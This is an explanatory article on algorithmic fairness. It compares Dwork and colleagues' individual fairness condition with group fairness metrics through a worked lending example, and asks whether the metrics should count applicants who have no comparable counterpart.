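# Fairness through awareness and whether group fairness metrics should count people who have no comparable counterpart

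## What do individual and group fairness compare?

Individual fairness and group fairness are two kinds of standard for judging whether automated decisions discriminate. Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Group fairness requires some statistic of the decisions, or of the errors in them, to be equal across groups such as men and women. Both belong to algorithmic fairness, a field that developed in computer science as lenders, employers and courts came to rely on statistical predictions about people.

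Dwork, Hardt and colleagues argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that a system can meet a group fairness standard and still treat individual members of the group in a blatantly unfair way. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) says their paper began what was arguably the field's first debate over fairness definitions. Part of the problem is that groups usually differ in income, schooling or credit history, sometimes so much that some members of one group resemble nobody in the other. A group average includes these people, but a comparison between similar people leaves them out, and researchers disagree about whether a fairness test should count them.

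### Classifiers, protected groups and base rates

A classifier is a rule that uses known facts about a person to predict something the decision-maker cannot yet observe. A lender, for example, might use an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether the applicant will repay. Usually the rule produces a score, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. Dwork and colleagues also allow the rule to be random, so each applicant has a probability of approval instead of a definite yes or no. "The lender approves half of these applicants" can then mean that each of them has a 50% chance of approval.

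A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not discriminate. According to the textbook chapter *Classification*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars American lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the predicted trait, here the share who would repay:

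P(Y = 1 | G = A)

Y = 1 stands for repayment, G stands for the group, and the vertical bar means "among those with". Groups often differ in their base rates and in the characteristics that lenders consider. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve figures from 2003 on 174,047 people, in which the distribution of credit scores depends strongly on race. A gap in approvals between two such groups could come from a lender's prejudice or from inequality that existed before anyone applied, and an auditor cannot determine which from the statistics alone.

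### What the group metrics average

All the common group metrics compare averages, but they differ in which people they average over. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) explains that they use averages because someone assessing a decision system may care less about random mistakes than about systematic patterns, and averaging over a group reveals those patterns.

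Statistical parity, which many researchers call demographic parity, takes the average over everybody. With Ŷ = 1 for an approval, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Statistical parity does not take repayment into account, so it can give odd results. In the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) imagines two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. A classifier that is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second gives half of each group the good outcome, so statistical parity holds. A lender who makes no mistakes can also violate statistical parity. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, lending to exactly those people produces unequal approval rates.

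Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds to meet both complaints. Their metric compares approval rates separately among the people who would repay and among the people who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1 this is the true positive rate, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. For y = 0 it is the false positive rate, the share of bad borrowers who get one. A lender with perfect foresight now passes even if the groups' base rates differ. Checking an ordinary lender is harder. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape* that repayment records exist only for applicants who received a loan, and these applicants are almost certainly unrepresentative of everyone who applied.

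Predictive parity swaps the condition and the event. It looks only at approved applicants and requires the same share of them to repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Some researchers call predictive parity "sufficiency", though strictly sufficiency is a slightly stronger condition that also covers rejected applicants. Castelnovo and colleagues describe predictive parity as the decision-maker's perspective, since a lender can check it on its own loans. No one expects exact equality in real data, so Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, define both statistical parity and predictive parity as keeping the gap between groups below a small tolerance.

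Even a careful lender generally cannot satisfy all three metrics when the groups have different base rates. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in each the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, which satisfies equalized odds. In the first group, 50 people would repay. The lender approves 40 of them and 10 people who will default, so 80% of its borrowers in that group repay. In the second group, only 20 people would repay. The lender approves 16 of them and 16 people who will default, so only 50% of its borrowers in that group repay. This violates predictive parity because the repayment rates differ, and it also violates statistical parity because the lender approved 50% of the first group and 32% of the second.

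*Classification* proves that when base rates differ, no two of the three metrics can both be satisfied except in special cases, such as a lender who never errs or one whose decisions are unrelated to repayment. When the chapter sets thresholds on real credit scores from 2003 to equalize acceptance rates by race, the false positive rate of the Black group is more than three times that of the Asian group. An auditor therefore has to choose a metric before measuring anything, which partly means choosing which people to average over.

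### Pairs instead of averages

Individual fairness compares people one-to-one, while group fairness compares averages across groups (*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, 2025). Dwork and colleagues define individual fairness using a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between any two people with respect to the task. The treatment of two people may differ by no more than that distance, whether they belong to the same group or to different ones.

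Individual fairness therefore constrains decisions only where there are similar people to compare, and it places almost no limit on how differently two very dissimilar people are treated. If a lender gives a loan to someone with an excellent credit history and refuses someone with a terrible one, comparing the two reveals nothing wrong, even if the lender dislikes the second person's group.

A group metric can move partway toward individual fairness. Castelnovo and colleagues describe conditional demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates only among applicants who match on a chosen characteristic, such as men and women with the same credit rating. It still averages, but over smaller sets of more similar people. Whether the metric is fair then depends on the characteristic chosen, since a credit rating can itself be biased.

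### Two lenders

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. A has 60 applicants with high credit scores and 40 with middle scores, while B has 40 with middle scores and 60 with low ones. We assume for now that the score band captures everything relevant to the loan, so applicants in the same band are similar and those in different bands are not. Two lenders each consider all 200 applications.

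| Credit score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Lender 1 approves | Lender 2 approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Middle | 40 | 40 | 50% | 25% of A, 70% of B |
| Low | 0 | 60 | 10% | 20% |
| Whole group | 100 | 100 | 74% of A, 26% of B | 40% of A, 40% of B |

*Counterpart Fairness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls people from different groups counterparts if they are similar with respect to the task. Every middle applicant has 40 counterparts in the other group. The 60 high scorers in A and the 60 low scorers in B have none, so 120 of the 200 applicants are non-comparable individuals.

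The overlap is the range of characteristics in which both groups have members, which here is the middle band. Outside the overlap, a comparison between groups is undefined. For example, an auditor can't check whether the lender approves high scorers at the same rate in A and B, because B has no high-scoring applicants and its approval rate among them would be zero divided by zero.

Whether a person is comparable depends on who else applied, so being non-comparable is not a judgment on the person. If a single high scorer joined group B, all 60 high scorers in A would gain a counterpart, though a comparison based on one person would be worth little.

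Real populations rarely fall into neat bands, so the overlap between groups is usually a range on a continuous scale. In an example from de Raaij, loan applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in one group and from 50% to 100% in the other. The overlap runs from 50% upward, and half of the first group lies outside it. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying applies the same rule to both groups, but the policy fails equalized odds because it turns away 56% of the people in the first group who would have repaid and about 42% of those in the second.

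Lender 1 resembles that bank. It looks only at the score. In A it approves 54 high scorers and 20 middle scorers, 74 in all. In B it approves 20 middle scorers and 6 low scorers, 26 in all. The statistical parity gap is therefore 48 points. The matched gap, which is the difference in outcomes between groups when only counterparts are compared, is zero, because a middle applicant has a 50% chance of approval in either group. Withholding the group label from Lender 1 would change nothing, since it never used the label. Castelnovo and colleagues make the same point about a lender that relies on ratings alone. If ratings differ between men and women, approval rates will too, and equalizing those rates would generally require a different threshold for each group.

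Lender 2 does treat the groups differently. In A it approves 30 high scorers and 10 middle scorers. In B it approves 28 middle scorers and 12 low scorers. Both groups have a 40% approval rate, so statistical parity holds exactly. But a middle scorer has a 25% chance of approval in A and a 70% chance in B, a matched gap of 45 points. Even a high scorer in A, at 50%, has a lower chance than a middle scorer in B. Google's *Fairness*, a course page for machine learning practitioners, warns that metrics that assess groups in aggregate may mask bias in individual predictions.

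The table does not record who would repay, so it cannot show whether either lender satisfies equalized odds or predictive parity. It does contain the data needed for statistical parity and the matched gap, which give opposite results. Two auditors can therefore work from the same files, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still disagree. One who compares approval rates across all 200 applicants will clear Lender 2 and object to Lender 1, while one who compares only the 80 middle applicants will do the reverse.

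Applicants could also object to either lender. Lender 1 turns away 74 of the 100 applicants in B, and it may not console them that middle scorers in A fared no better than those in B. Lender 2 turns away 30 of the 40 middle scorers in A but only 12 of the 40 in B, and it would struggle to explain the difference to an applicant who had seen a file from each group.

Public intuition gives some support to the second complaint. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a user study, found that participants who learned that groups differed in performance tended to favor options that preserved the difference over strict equality. This is evidence about what people perceive as fair, and they may be wrong, particularly if earlier discrimination caused the difference. Which of the two lenders is unfair, and does the answer depend on who is counted?

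## What did Dwork and colleagues propose in 2012?

Dwork and colleagues would fault Lender 2 for giving middle scorers in A and B such different chances of a loan. Lender 1 meets their standard, provided its score bands are far enough apart to justify the differences between its approval rates. Their paper is dated November 2011, but later work dates it to 2012 because they published it that January at ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science.

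Their motivating case came from advertising. In 2010 The Wall Street Journal reported that the credit card company Capital One was using a tracking network called x+1 to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The network placed each visitor in one of 66 categories, such as "White Picket Fences", for people aged 25 to 44 with children and a median household income just over $50,000. The worry was that this could lead to steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers toward worse credit offers.

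Dwork and colleagues assumed that nobody could trust or audit the company buying this information, which they call the vendor. They therefore applied their fairness requirement to the earlier step, in which the network sorts visitors into categories. If two visitors have similar chances of landing in each category, a vendor that sees only the category cannot treat them very differently, however it uses that category. In the loan example, the lender both sorts the applicants and decides how to treat them.

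### Blindness and statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues reject "fairness through blindness", which tries to prevent discrimination by deleting the protected trait from the data and deciding on what remains, because the remaining data often reveal the trait anyway. For example, deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a man's Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that he is gay. An informal study they cite predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends. In redlining, banks similarly use location as a substitute, refusing services to whole neighborhoods because the residents are poor or people of color.

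Statistical parity deals with such substitutes directly. If both groups get loans at the same rate, learning that someone got a loan reveals nothing about which group they belong to. Dwork and colleagues grant that this is useful, but they use three examples to argue that statistical parity can still be blatantly unfair to individuals.

They call one of these reduced utility. Suppose a minority steers its most talented students toward science and engineering and its less talented ones toward finance, while the majority does the opposite. An organization that wants talented people and selects for economics can take the same share of both groups and still pick the wrong members of the minority. This hurts both the organization and the students it passes over. The organization may not notice, because the majority is much larger and the rule is accurate for most people. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine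 interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork traced the paper's title to this example, with "awareness" meaning cross-cultural awareness. A better classifier would treat a minority student of math as similar to a majority student of finance, which requires using group membership.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a vendor deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify discrimination later. The same pattern can arise without malice. If auditors count a firm's interviews with minority candidates, the firm might fill the quota carelessly while choosing its other candidates with care. It would pass the audit, but the minority candidates would do worse in the interviews.

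The remaining example is subset targeting. Statistical parity for a group does not imply parity for smaller groups within it, so an advertiser could show an ad to members of a protected group who are likely to want the product and to outsiders who are very unlikely to. Both groups see the ad equally often, but a click strongly suggests membership in the protected group. Dwork and colleagues also describe an advertiser who must maintain statistical parity for people with HIV but mainly wants to reach those with AIDS. The advertiser can show the ad more often to people with AIDS and compensate by showing it less often to people who have HIV without AIDS.

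These examples are stronger objections to statistical parity than to group metrics in general. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers an algorithm that swaps the scores of many qualified and unqualified members of one group. The group's average score stays the same, but its error rates change, so comparing false positive and false negative rates would expose a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind. The 2012 paper does not discuss equalized odds, which compares these rates, because it was not introduced until 2016. Subset targeting is harder to detect with group metrics, since any average over a group can hide what happens to part of it.

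### The similarity metric and the Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues start instead from individuals. Let V be the set of people to classify. A rule M assigns each person x a set of probabilities, Mx, over the possible outcomes. For a lender with two possible answers, Mx amounts to x's chance of approval. Let d be the similarity metric, and let D be a second function that measures how far apart two people's outcome probabilities are. The Lipschitz condition is

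D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y in V

The term "Lipschitz" comes from mathematics, where a Lipschitz function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and D is the difference between their chances of approval, those chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The condition would be very hard to satisfy without randomness. De Raaij notes that American lenders commonly use a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans. Applicants with scores of 619 and 620 are nearly identical, yet the first has a 0% chance of approval and the second has a 100% chance. A lender that randomizes can let the chance of approval rise gradually with the score, but it will then sometimes refuse the better of two applicants, which harms that applicant as well as the lender.

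In the loan example, suppose the distance is 0.4 between high and middle scorers, 0.4 between middle and low scorers, 0.8 between high and low scorers, and zero between people in the same band. A lender that never randomizes could then satisfy the condition only by approving all 200 applicants or refusing all of them.

The judgment about fairness lies mostly in choosing the distances between people. Dwork and colleagues wanted these to reflect the truth about who is similar for the task, or failing that, society's best approximation. They did not want the vendor to choose the metric, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose one. They also expected it to be public and open to continual revision. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that this was a "sunshine" situation, in which people should have the right to argue about the metric and influence how it evolves.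 In the paper, Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying the availability of such a metric is among the most challenging parts of the framework.

### The linear program

A lender can always satisfy the Lipschitz condition by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, but then it gains nothing from knowing anything about its applicants. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the best rule among all those that satisfy the condition. The decision-maker supplies a loss function, L(x, a), which gives the cost of assigning outcome a to person x. The problem is then to

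minimize the average over x of Σₐ Mx(a) L(x, a)

subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y

with Mx a probability distribution for every x

For the distances D that they consider, this is a linear program: the quantity to minimize and all the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities. Standard software can solve such problems efficiently. If p(x) is x's chance of approval, each pair of applicants adds two constraints, p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) and p(y) − p(x) ≤ d(x, y). The 200 loan applicants form 19,900 pairs, so the lender must satisfy 39,800 of these constraints.

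Suppose a lender loses one unit whenever it refuses a high scorer or approves a low scorer, and breaks even on middle scorers. With no fairness condition, it would approve every high scorer and no low scorer, for a loss of zero. Under the fairness condition, the approval rates for high and low scorers can be at most 80 points apart, and the smallest achievable loss is 12 units. Lender 1 achieves this by refusing, on average, 6 of the 60 high scorers and approving 6 of the 60 low scorers. Approving 100% of high scorers, 60% of middle scorers and 20% of low scorers gives the same loss. Giving everyone the same chance of approval would result in a loss of 60 units.

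The decision-maker can choose any loss function but cannot change the constraint. A lender that wants to refuse one middle scorer and approve another can assign an enormous loss to doing otherwise, and the linear program will still give both the same chance of approval. Decision-makers with opposite aims can also use the same metric. Dwork and colleagues mention one advertiser seeking people with good credit and another with a product for people with low credit, and both could use a metric of creditworthiness.

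### What "every pair" means

The Lipschitz condition applies to all 19,900 pairs in the loan example, including pairs within a group and pairs of people who have little in common. The table leaves out the 5,100 pairs who share both a group and a band, because each lender treats both people in each of these pairs the same way.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Distance | Difference under Lender 1 | Difference under Lender 2 |
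|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in A, middle in A | 2,400 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| High in A, middle in B | 2,400 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Middle in A, middle in B | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Middle in A, low in B | 2,400 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Middle in B, low in B | 2,400 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| High in A, low in B | 3,600 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Lender 1 only just satisfies the condition, since every difference in treatment equals the distance between the people. Lender 2 violates it for 4,000 pairs. Most are within B, where the lender separates middle from low scorers by 50 points when the metric allows 40. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) measures a model's fairness by the largest ratio of the difference in treatment to the distance between the people, and counts the model as fair if that ratio is at most 1. Lender 1 has a ratio of exactly 1. Lender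 2 has a ratio of 1.25 among the pairs within B, and no finite ratio for two middle scorers from different groups, because their distance is zero.

A high scorer and a low scorer are at distance 0.8, so a lender may give one of them an 85% chance of getting a loan and the other 5%. The condition applies to them but rules out very little, and at distance 1 it would rule out nothing.

The condition limits differences in treatment but never requires any. Eva proposes an "inverse Lipschitz condition", which requires the difference in treatment to be at least as large as the distance, and argues that it is just as well motivated. If women reoffend much less often than men, it seems unfair to predict the same risk for both. The 2012 condition also doesn't determine who should be treated better. A lender that approved 10% of high scorers, 50% of middle scorers and 90% of low scorers would satisfy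 it just as exactly as Lender 1 does. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* uses counterexamples to argue that similar treatment doesn't guarantee fairness, and this lender seems to be an example of the problem. It is probably safest to read the condition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

Applying the condition to every pair protects individuals, which an average cannot do. Dwork and colleagues describe "reverse tokenism", in which a bank accused of discrimination points to an obviously better qualified applicant from the other group whom it also refused. Suppose Lender 1 deliberately refuses one high scorer in A for this purpose. Its approval rate in A falls only from 74% to 73.1%. But that applicant's chance of a loan is 90 percentage points below that of 59 other high scorers and 50 below that of 80 middle scorers, and all 139 of those pairs violate the condition.

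The condition also rules out the self-fulfilling prophecy, at least in this example. Suppose a lender treats A as Lender 2 does, approving 50% of high scorers and 25% of middle scorers, but approves 40% of B at random. Statistical parity holds at 40%. The only pairs that violate the condition are the 1,600 pairs of middle scorers from different groups, in which one person has a 25% chance of approval and the other 40%. Without the people in the overlap, no pair would violate the condition. Eva likewise notes that the condition can detect this kind of unfairness only if the metric places the mistreated applicant close to someone the algorithm treated properly.

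Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, show how much protection is lost by averaging over pairs. They consider a weaker rule under which the average difference in treatment between members of two groups may not exceed the average distance between them. If one group has better credit overall, a lender could then treat all of its members better than everyone in the other group, even when the first group's member is unqualified and the second's is qualified. In the loan example, the average distance between someone in A and someone in B is 0.48, so a lender could ignore credit scores, approve 60% of A and 12% of B, and still satisfy the averaged rule. Approval rates for middle scorers in the two groups would then differ by 48 percentage points.

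### Two measures of different treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D, and these differ most for people who are far apart. The total variation distance between two sets of outcome probabilities, P and Q, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between two chances of approval, as in the table. It can never exceed 1, so the metric's designer has to fit every degree of dissimilarity between 0 and 1, with very dissimilar people close to 1. Dwork and colleagues consider this a weakness.

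The alternative is the relative ℓ∞ distance (read "relative l-infinity"), which uses ratios. It takes the outcome for which the two people's chances have the largest ratio, and returns the logarithm of that ratio:

D_∞(P, Q) = maxₐ log max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}

This distance has no upper limit, so the metric can be unbounded too. Similar people are at a distance well below 1, and the constraint is weak for people at a distance well above 1. At distance 5, one person may be up to 148 times as likely as the other to get a given outcome. But the constraint never vanishes, because if one applicant has no chance of a loan, nobody at any finite distance from that applicant may have a chance either. A lender with a fixed cutoff could satisfy the total variation version by placing everyone it approves at distance 1 from everyone it refuses, but it can't satisfy the relative version at any finite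 distance.

The relative version is also more sensitive to rare outcomes because it uses ratios. Chances of 1% and 2% are 0.01 apart in total variation but 0.69 apart in relative distance. Lender 1 would fail the relative version with the distances used so far. It refuses 10% of high scorers and 50% of middle scorers, a ratio of five, which gives a relative distance of 1.61 when only 0.4 is allowed. For Lender 1 to pass, a regulator would have to set neighboring bands at least 1.61 apart and the high and low bands at least 2.20 apart.

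Dwork had used the same kind of ratio in differential privacy, her earlier method for publishing statistics without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. That method requires similar databases to produce similar answers. Dwork and colleagues say their fairness condition generalizes this idea, with people in place of databases.

### The largest possible gap between groups

Lender 1 satisfies the total variation version of the Lipschitz condition but approves 74% of A and 26% of B, so individual fairness does not guarantee statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that if d is a metric and no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap in approval rates that any rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups.

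The earthmover distance treats group A as a pile of earth, spread over the places where its members are, and finds the least work needed to reshape it into group B. Let h(x, y) be the share of the earth that travels from x to y. Then

d_EM(A, B) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

where the amounts leaving each place must add up to A's share there, and the amounts arriving must add up to B's. Any set of movements that meets these requirements is a transport map. It uses the whole of both groups, including people who have no counterpart.

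In the loan example, 60% of A's earth lies in the high band and 40% in the middle band, while B needs 40% in the middle and 60% in the low band. One transport map leaves the middle alone and carries the high earth straight to the low band:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Another moves 40% from high to middle, 40% from middle to low, and the remaining 20% from high to low:

(0.4 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.48

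No transport map has a smaller average distance, so the earthmover distance is 0.48, which equals Lender 1's gap of 48 points. Lender 1 satisfies the condition, and no lender that satisfies it can have a larger gap between groups.

One half of the proof is short. Take any rule that satisfies the condition and any transport map. Because the map pairs the whole of A with the whole of B, the difference between the groups' approval rates is the average difference within the pairs, and the condition limits each of those:

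rate in A − rate in B = Σ h(x, y) [p(x) − p(y)] ≤ Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

This holds for every transport map, including the one with the smallest average distance, so no gap can exceed the earthmover distance. Probability theorists call such a map a coupling.

Dwork and colleagues use duality to prove the other half, that some rule reaches this limit. Every linear program that minimizes one quantity has a partner, called its dual, that maximizes another, and when an optimal solution exists, the two have the same optimal value. The dual of the earthmover program assigns each person x a number p(x) so that the difference between the two groups' averages is as large as possible and p(x) − p(y) never exceeds d(x, y). These limits on the differences are the Lipschitz constraints, so the solution is a lending rule whose gap equals the earthmover distance, provided its numbers can serve as probabilities.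 They can, because subtracting the lowest number from all of them makes the lowest 0 and leaves every difference unchanged, and since no distance exceeds 1, the highest is then at most 1.

Both assumptions matter. If a regulator multiplied all the distances in the loan example by five, the earthmover distance would be 2.4, but a gap in approval rates cannot exceed 1. The assumption that d is a metric includes the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two people is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose the regulator raised the distance between high and low scorers to 1 and left the others at 0.4. Because each group's approval rate must still be within 40 percentage points of the middle scorers' rate, the high and low scorers' rates could differ by at most 80 points. The largest gap would therefore remain 0.48, but the earthmover distance would rise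 to 0.52. With the relative ℓ∞ distance in place of total variation, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap. Dwork and colleagues left open how close a rule's gap can come to that limit.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) restates the theorem as saying that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the Wasserstein distance, another name for the earthmover distance, is small. This is right about what the condition guarantees, but a particular lender can satisfy both standards even when the groups are far apart, for example by giving all 200 applicants a 40% chance. Dwork gave Quanta Magazine the example of a college that applies a single standardized test cutoff to two groups with very different scores, which will not produce group fairness. For groups this far apart, the 2012 paper proposes "fair affirmative action",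 which imposes statistical parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups.

Lender 1's entire gap comes from the 120 non-comparable people, because the middle scorers contribute equally to both groups' approval rates. The other 60% of A have a 90% chance of approval and the other 60% of B have a 10% chance, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or 48 points. The matched gap excludes these 120 people, but the Lipschitz condition includes them and allows for their differences by an amount that the metric sets. If the regulator halved every distance, the largest permissible gap would fall to 24 points, and Lender 1 would violate the condition even though its decisions had not changed and its matched gap was still zero.

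### Later versions with fewer pairs

Some researchers still use the condition much as Dwork and colleagues wrote it. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies it to language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions, so that similar questions paired with similar options receive similar scores. Others have weakened the condition because they found it too demanding to require it for every pair.

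Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, adjust the output of an existing model to make it individually fair. The original condition requires on the order of n² constraints for n people, so enforcing it is slow on large datasets. In their tests, enforcing it also moved the outputs far from the model's own and hurt performance, which they attribute to the constraints on dissimilar people. They therefore enforce the condition only for pairs of people closer than a threshold.

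With a threshold below 0.4, the loan example keeps only the 6,700 pairs within the same band. A lender could approve every high scorer, half of the middle scorers and no low scorers, and its loss would fall from 12 units to zero. But the approval rates would be 80% in A and 20% in B. Dropping the distant pairs raises the largest permissible gap from 48 percentage points to 60, because the theorem's guarantee depended on those pairs. The accuracy that Petersen and colleagues recover comes partly from being allowed to treat non-comparable people more differently.

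Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, were concerned instead with fairness to people outside the training data. The 2012 linear program finds fair decisions for the people in a given dataset, but most machine learning systems are then used to judge new people. A rule that satisfies the condition for every pair in the training data may violate it for some pairs in the wider population. Requiring the rule to satisfy it for every pair in that population can also make learning intractable. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, Rothblum and Yona construct a task for which a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate rule exists, but any efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair is barely more accurate than random guessing.

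Rothblum and Yona's remedy is to require the condition, with a little slack, for all but a small fraction of pairs. This protects every group that is not too small, but they acknowledge that it does not protect single individuals. In the loan example, the token rejectee's 139 violations are 0.7% of all pairs, so a lender allowed violations in 1% of pairs could refuse that high scorer and pass.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that even a local condition on pairs can be too strict, because a few difficult comparisons may force large changes to a model. Instead, they score each person by the difference between that person's prediction and a weighted average of their neighbors' predictions, with closer neighbors counting for more. The token rejectee would stand out with a score close to 0.9. Under Lender 2, every middle scorer would get 0.225,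 since the average chance in that band is 47.5%.

A person with no neighbors automatically scores zero, because the average then includes only that person. Zhao and Ng warn that this zero does not mean the same as a zero for someone with real comparators, and they report separately how much of the population has any. Everyone in the loan example has neighbors. Each high scorer has 59 in the same band, but all 59 are in group A, so a high scorer's zero does not measure how the lender would treat a similar applicant from group B.

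## Do group metrics require everyone to be counted, and can that mislead?

An average over all of group A includes its high scorers, even though group B has no comparable members. In the September 2024 version of *Counterpart Fairness*, Wang and colleagues object that group metrics in general "require to include all non-comparable individuals", which they liken to comparing apples with oranges. They cite *Fairness Through Awareness* and Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) for this.

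Neither citation quite supports the word "require". Dwork and colleagues define statistical parity between two sets of people, S and T, up to a tolerance ε:

D_tv(μ_S, μ_T) ≤ ε

Here μ_S is the average of the outcome probabilities in S, so for a yes-or-no decision the left side is the gap in approval rates. Dwork and colleagues usually let S be a protected group and T everyone else, so every member counts. But the definition works for any two sets, so if S is the middle scorers in A and T is the middle scorers in B, the same formula gives the matched gap. Dwork and colleagues introduce statistical parity mainly to argue that it is inadequate, and the condition they prefer hardly restricts how a lender treats two very dissimilar people. Wang and colleagues cite "Fairness Through Awareness" elsewhere as the origin of individual fairness.

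Binns describes group measures as comparing outcomes, errors or calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) across groups. He reports that the groups are often too coarse. A rule could pass a test for sex and another for race and still be unfair to Black women. He also says that unless features and outcomes have the same distribution in every group, the intuition behind individual fairness will always seem to be violated somewhere. This is close to Wang and colleagues' worry, but it concerns a tension between two standards and doesn't settle whom a metric has to include.

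Statistical parity, as auditors normally use it, requires everyone to be counted, because auditors divide the number of approvals in each group by the total number of people in that group.

Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, make the opposite complaint about individual fairness. They write that it compares only similar people, so an employer can compare applicants with similar work experience but cannot rank the whole pool. The Lipschitz condition does cover dissimilar pairs, but Carey and Wu are right about the ranking because the condition never determines which person should do better.

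In the loan example, middle scorers make up 40% of each group, so the gap in approval rates splits into two parts:

gap = 0.4 × (middle in A − middle in B) + 0.6 × (high in A − low in B)

For Lender 1 this is 0 + 48 points, and for Lender 2 it is −18 + 18. Lender 2 reaches exact statistical parity only because the advantage of A's high scorers over B's low scorers happens to cancel the lender's harsher treatment of A's middle scorers.

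### Who is in each denominator

Each of these metrics compares fractions, and the people in the denominators are the people being compared. Some of the metrics depend on repayment, so suppose that in the loan example, 50 of the 60 high scorers would repay, as would 20 of the 40 middle scorers in each group and 10 of the 60 low scorers. The base rate is then 70% in A and 30% in B. Neither lender knows who would repay, so good and bad borrowers in the same group and band have the same chance of approval.

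The gaps below are in percentage points, A minus B.

| Metric | People compared in A | People compared in B | Share with no counterpart | Gap, Lender 1 | Gap, Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 100 | 100 | 60% | 48 | 0 |
| Conditional parity, middle band | 40 | 40 | 0% | 0 | −45 |
| Equalized odds, would repay | 70 | 30 | 60% | 42 | −10 |
| Equalized odds, would default | 30 | 70 | 60% | 42 | −1 |
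| Predictive parity, Lender 1 | 74 | 26 | 60% | 32 | – |
| Predictive parity, Lender 2 | 40 | 40 | 52.5% | – | 35 |

Conditional parity, which compares only applicants who match on a chosen characteristic, is the clearest exception to Wang and colleagues' claim. Carey and Wu write it with a legitimate factor L, such as a credit score:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = ℓ, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = ℓ, G = B)

If L is the score band, this is a group metric that leaves out all 120 non-comparable applicants, because the comparison is undefined in the high and low bands. It works only if L is fine enough. Suppose an auditor merges the high and middle bands into one "acceptable" category. Lender 1 then approves 74% of the acceptable applicants in A and 50% of those in B. This 24-point gap appears even though the lender's decisions haven't changed, because A's acceptable applicants are mostly high scorers and B's are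 all middle scorers.

Equalized odds compares good borrowers only with good borrowers, but this leaves the share of people without a counterpart unchanged. The true positive rate covers 100 people instead of 200, and 60 of those 100 have no counterpart. A's good borrowers are 50 high scorers and 20 middle scorers, and B's are 20 middle scorers and 10 low scorers. All of them would repay, but the lender could not see that when it decided. It could see that the high scorers had an 83% chance of repaying and the low scorers a 17% chance.

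Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, identify when conditioning on the outcome compares similar people. People who share an outcome must have the same mix of characteristics in each group, a situation known as label shift, and the model must not use the group label. This doesn't hold for the loan applicants, but it might for a disease that causes the same symptoms in everyone and is more common in one group.

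A defender of equalized odds could reply that only repayment matters for a loan, so all applicants who would repay are similar for the task. On that view, all 100 good borrowers are comparable, and Lender 1 wrongs B's good borrowers by approving only 11 of the 30. That is a reasonable demand, but Lender 1 could meet it only by finding better information about its applicants or by using different standards for the two groups. The 42-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Lender 1 now treats similar applicants differently.

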